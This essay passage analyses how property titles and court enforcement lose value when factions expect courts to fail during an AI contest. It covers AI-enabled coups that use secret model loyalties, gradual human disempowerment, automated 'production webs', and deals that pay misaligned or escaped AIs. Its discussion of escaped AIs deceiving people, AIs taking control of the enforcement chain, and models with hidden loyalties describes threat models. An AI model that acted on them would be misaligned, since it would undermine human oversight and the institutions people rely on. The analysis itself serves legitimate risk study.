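Suppose both factions expect enforcement to last another six months on average. Then λ in the formula for a held asset is 2 a year, and with r at 10% a permanent title is worth 0.1/2.1, or about 5% of its secure price. The price of a site that earns 10 a year would fall from 100 to a little under 5, about half a year's earnings. This may happen while every court is still open and every bailiff at work, because most of the price came from earnings expected in years when the courts will probably no longer be enforcing titles.

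A chance that someone will later restore the old titles can be worth more than those last months of use. If a lost title has a 2% chance of restoration each year, it is worth about 21% today, compared with 5% if there is no chance of restoration. In Bosnia, foreign governments wanted the old owners to return. After an AI contest, restoration would depend on whether the winner had any reason to want it.

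The fall in price also weakens the courts' power to deter a faction that still has property. Suppose a rival owns assets with a secure price of 100 and could steal weights worth 20 to it. A court would confiscate all its assets but could not recover every copy of the weights. With secure courts, the rival would lose 80 on balance. If it expects the courts to last only six more months, its assets are worth 5, so it risks 5 to gain 20. The theft starts to pay once the rival expects the courts to last less than two and a half years. Each such theft gives other factions a reason to expect the courts to end sooner, which can lead to more thefts.

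The same average of six months gives very different odds to promises that fall due at different times.

| Legal service | Falls due after | Chance that courts still work then |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute for the next day | 1 day | 99.5% |
| A technician's weekly wage | 1 week | 96% |
| A month's electricity | 1 month | 85% |
| Chips on order | 6 months | 37% |
| Damages after a trial | 18 months | 5% |
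| Payment held for an AI by a foundation | 5 years | about 1 in 22,000 |

Long-term promises therefore fail first, and access to things already in use fails last. A cloud company would keep selling compute by the day to a faction that could no longer get a five-year contract from anyone.

This is awkward for Redwood Research's proposal to pay misaligned AIs through a foundation, because most of the money would stay invested until civilisation was stable again. Redwood Research recognises that the delay suits only AIs that don't heavily discount the future. A hazard rate reduces the value of a late payment just as impatience does. Redwood Research also recommends paying an AI immediately if it can show at once that it has kept its side of the deal.

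### A sudden seizure of the state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how the expected lifespan of courts could suddenly shrink. Coups have always needed many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part. If AI systems do their work, a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could seize power with very few human helpers.

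Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three main dangers. A leader might replace staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone might build a secret loyalty into a model that the government later buys for its army or ministries. Or a small group might have sole use of AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They want developers to build AIs that refuse to help with coups, outsiders to inspect models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems.

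After such a coup the land registry would probably open as usual the next morning, but it would serve the new rulers. A rival faction's bank accounts would be the easiest target because the rulers could have them frozen without sending anyone to seize anything. Owners the new rulers need, such as chip makers, might keep their property for years.

The coup's leader would also risk losing power to his own AI soldiers. He would have to trust them with enough power to beat the human ones, and afterwards he would have few people left to keep them in check. If the AIs had goals of their own, they could take control of the enforcement chain from him, and any title he had granted to his supporters might last only until then.

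Even in Afghanistan, the collapse took time because it depended on the decisions of thousands of frightened men. An instruction could reach every AI system in a fleet at once, so people would have less time to notice and move their property. The prices of long-dated titles might fall earlier, though, if many people saw the preparations.

### Titles that survive while control goes

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose control without a coup. They think states serve their citizens largely because they need them to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and interpret the laws. If AIs do most of the work, the state gets most of its revenue from AI companies and has less reason to care whether citizens prosper. An automated police force has no officers who might refuse an order. Laws that AIs draft for other AIs may become too complex for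 people to understand. Elections, courts and registers could continue, but with less and less effect on what happens.

An owner can lose economic power without ever losing a court case. If her property holds its value while the rest of the economy grows by 20% a year, her share of all wealth halves about every four years, and after twenty years it is under 3% of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues think she might live comfortably at first while her money had less and less influence. Later, AI companies could outbid her for land and energy until she struggled to afford necessities, even though her title was still valid. The researchers cite English landowners, who lost power to industrialists during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages.

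Their best evidence about states comes from countries that live on oil revenue, whose rulers tend to listen less to citizens because they do not need to tax them. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy with strong courts long before it found oil. That suggests institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, at least for some decades. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its police and courts, so it is only a partial test of the argument.

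*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while people still did much of the state's work, the process would stop well short of the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh combines the slow and sudden routes. In her account, small harms gradually weaken institutions until they collapse after an event they would once have survived.

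In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described an earlier version of the slow story that has more to do with courts, the "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. The most automated ones, in materials, property, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other. Human banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. American competition law focuses mainly on harm to consumers, and the companies' goods are so cheap that such harm is hard to prove in court. Even board members cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the companies are too well defended to stop.

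Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In the banking version, regulators demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries that require less reporting. The result is the same each time, whichever firm goes first, because competition keeps pushing in the same direction. He concluded that fixing one company or one AI system would not be enough.

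A fair objection to Critch's story is that a fully automated company could still be loyal to its shareholders, competing as well as the others and spending its profits as its owners wished. Critch's ending therefore requires that owners have lost control of their companies or that the AIs were never loyal. The law lets shareholders replace disloyal management by voting in new directors. But they have to detect the disloyalty first, and Arm's experience in China suggests that a vote may only start a long dispute. By then, the web of companies in Critch's story could be running without a bank that answers to a court.

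### Whether humans can rely on courts for longer

In a contest with an escaped AI, humans would have the advantage of using the courts openly. A company that acts for an escaped AI could lose its bank account as soon as somebody found out. Other AIs would also find the escaped AI's promises hard to trust, because it would be planning to deceive people and break the law. Humans can sign contracts that other humans will enforce, and an AI that sides with them shares some of that protection. A deal doesn't require all of humanity to agree, since a few people with money can make a credible offer.

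Redwood Research adds that humans can bargain now, whereas a more powerful future AI cannot yet make a rival offer because it does not exist. It calls an AI "early" if it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Suppose such control is worth 100 to an early AI, and humans promise it 5 in five years if it cooperates. Ignoring interest, the promise is worth more than a 1% chance of control as long as the yearly hazard rate of court failure is below about 32%. If the AI's chance is 4%, the limit falls to about 4.5%. A payment of 5 today is better in both cases, provided the AI can use it at once.

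AIs might manage without promises or courts if each kept some means of hurting the others after a takeover. Humans would find it hard to offer an AI the same security. A few people can give it money, but they would struggle to give it rights that later governments will not reverse, and weapons would be harder still. An AI with modest wants might be satisfied with a cryptocurrency wallet, but one that wanted a large share of the future would probably need a government's backing for any deal and would have to judge how long that government would last.

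Humans can therefore probably rely on the courts for longer than an escaped AI can, but this advantage shrinks the less time the courts have left. The advantage is also weaker against a faction that includes humans, such as an AI company allied with a general, because that faction could use the same courts.

### How much enforcement machines do in late 2026

There seems to be no official figure for the share of enforcement that is automated. Kolt's examples mostly concern writing and research. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft legislation, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to draft regulations. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions, and some admitted this after lawyers noticed errors in their rulings.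 Kolt treats AI agents that decide which laws to enforce, and against whom, as a matter for the future.

Ordinary software has automated more of the enforcement that involves money. For about a decade, Chinese courts have been able to find and freeze debtors' deposits through an online system linked to thousands of banks. Speed cameras in many countries produce fines with little human work. A person still has to evict a tenant or arrest someone who resists, and in most countries a human judge still signs the order.

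For now, a faction trying to control physical enforcement would have to persuade, bribe or deceive many people. It could interfere with bank freezes and register entries more easily, since a stolen login might be enough. That fits the order in which services would fail, because long-dated titles rely heavily on registers, and a person can still guard a door when the register is wrong.

### Warning signs

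The last three rows of the table draw on ways that Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure the gradual loss of human influence. The other signs follow from the conditions a court order depends on.

| Sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Lenders, landlords and chip makers shorten their terms or ask for payment in advance | They expect the courts to fail sooner |
| A powerful firm ignores an emergency order and nothing happens | Officers will no longer act against some owners |
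| Data centres cut their ties to the grid and replace human technicians | Court orders have fewer people to reach |
| Large AI companies settle trades with one another outside the banks | A freeze reaches less of their money |
| Police, courts and registers buy their AI from the same one or two firms | One faction could capture them all together |
| AI systems take a larger part in legal and security work | Fewer people are in a position to refuse an order |
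| Laws grow too complex for lawyers to follow without AI | Owners can no longer check whether courts treat them fairly |
| Companies let AIs make major decisions and spend money without human approval | Shareholders' votes control less of the business |

The signs in the last three rows could all appear while property prices rise, because the formula includes only the risk that an owner will lose the title or its income. Shares in an automated company may become very valuable while their votes matter less and less. Prices are more useful as a warning of sudden seizure, but they can be wrong about that too. AerCap's war-risk insurers had charged as though the chance of losing a plane in any year were about one in 50,000. A lender who starts to insist on weekly repayment gives better evidence, since doing so loses him business.
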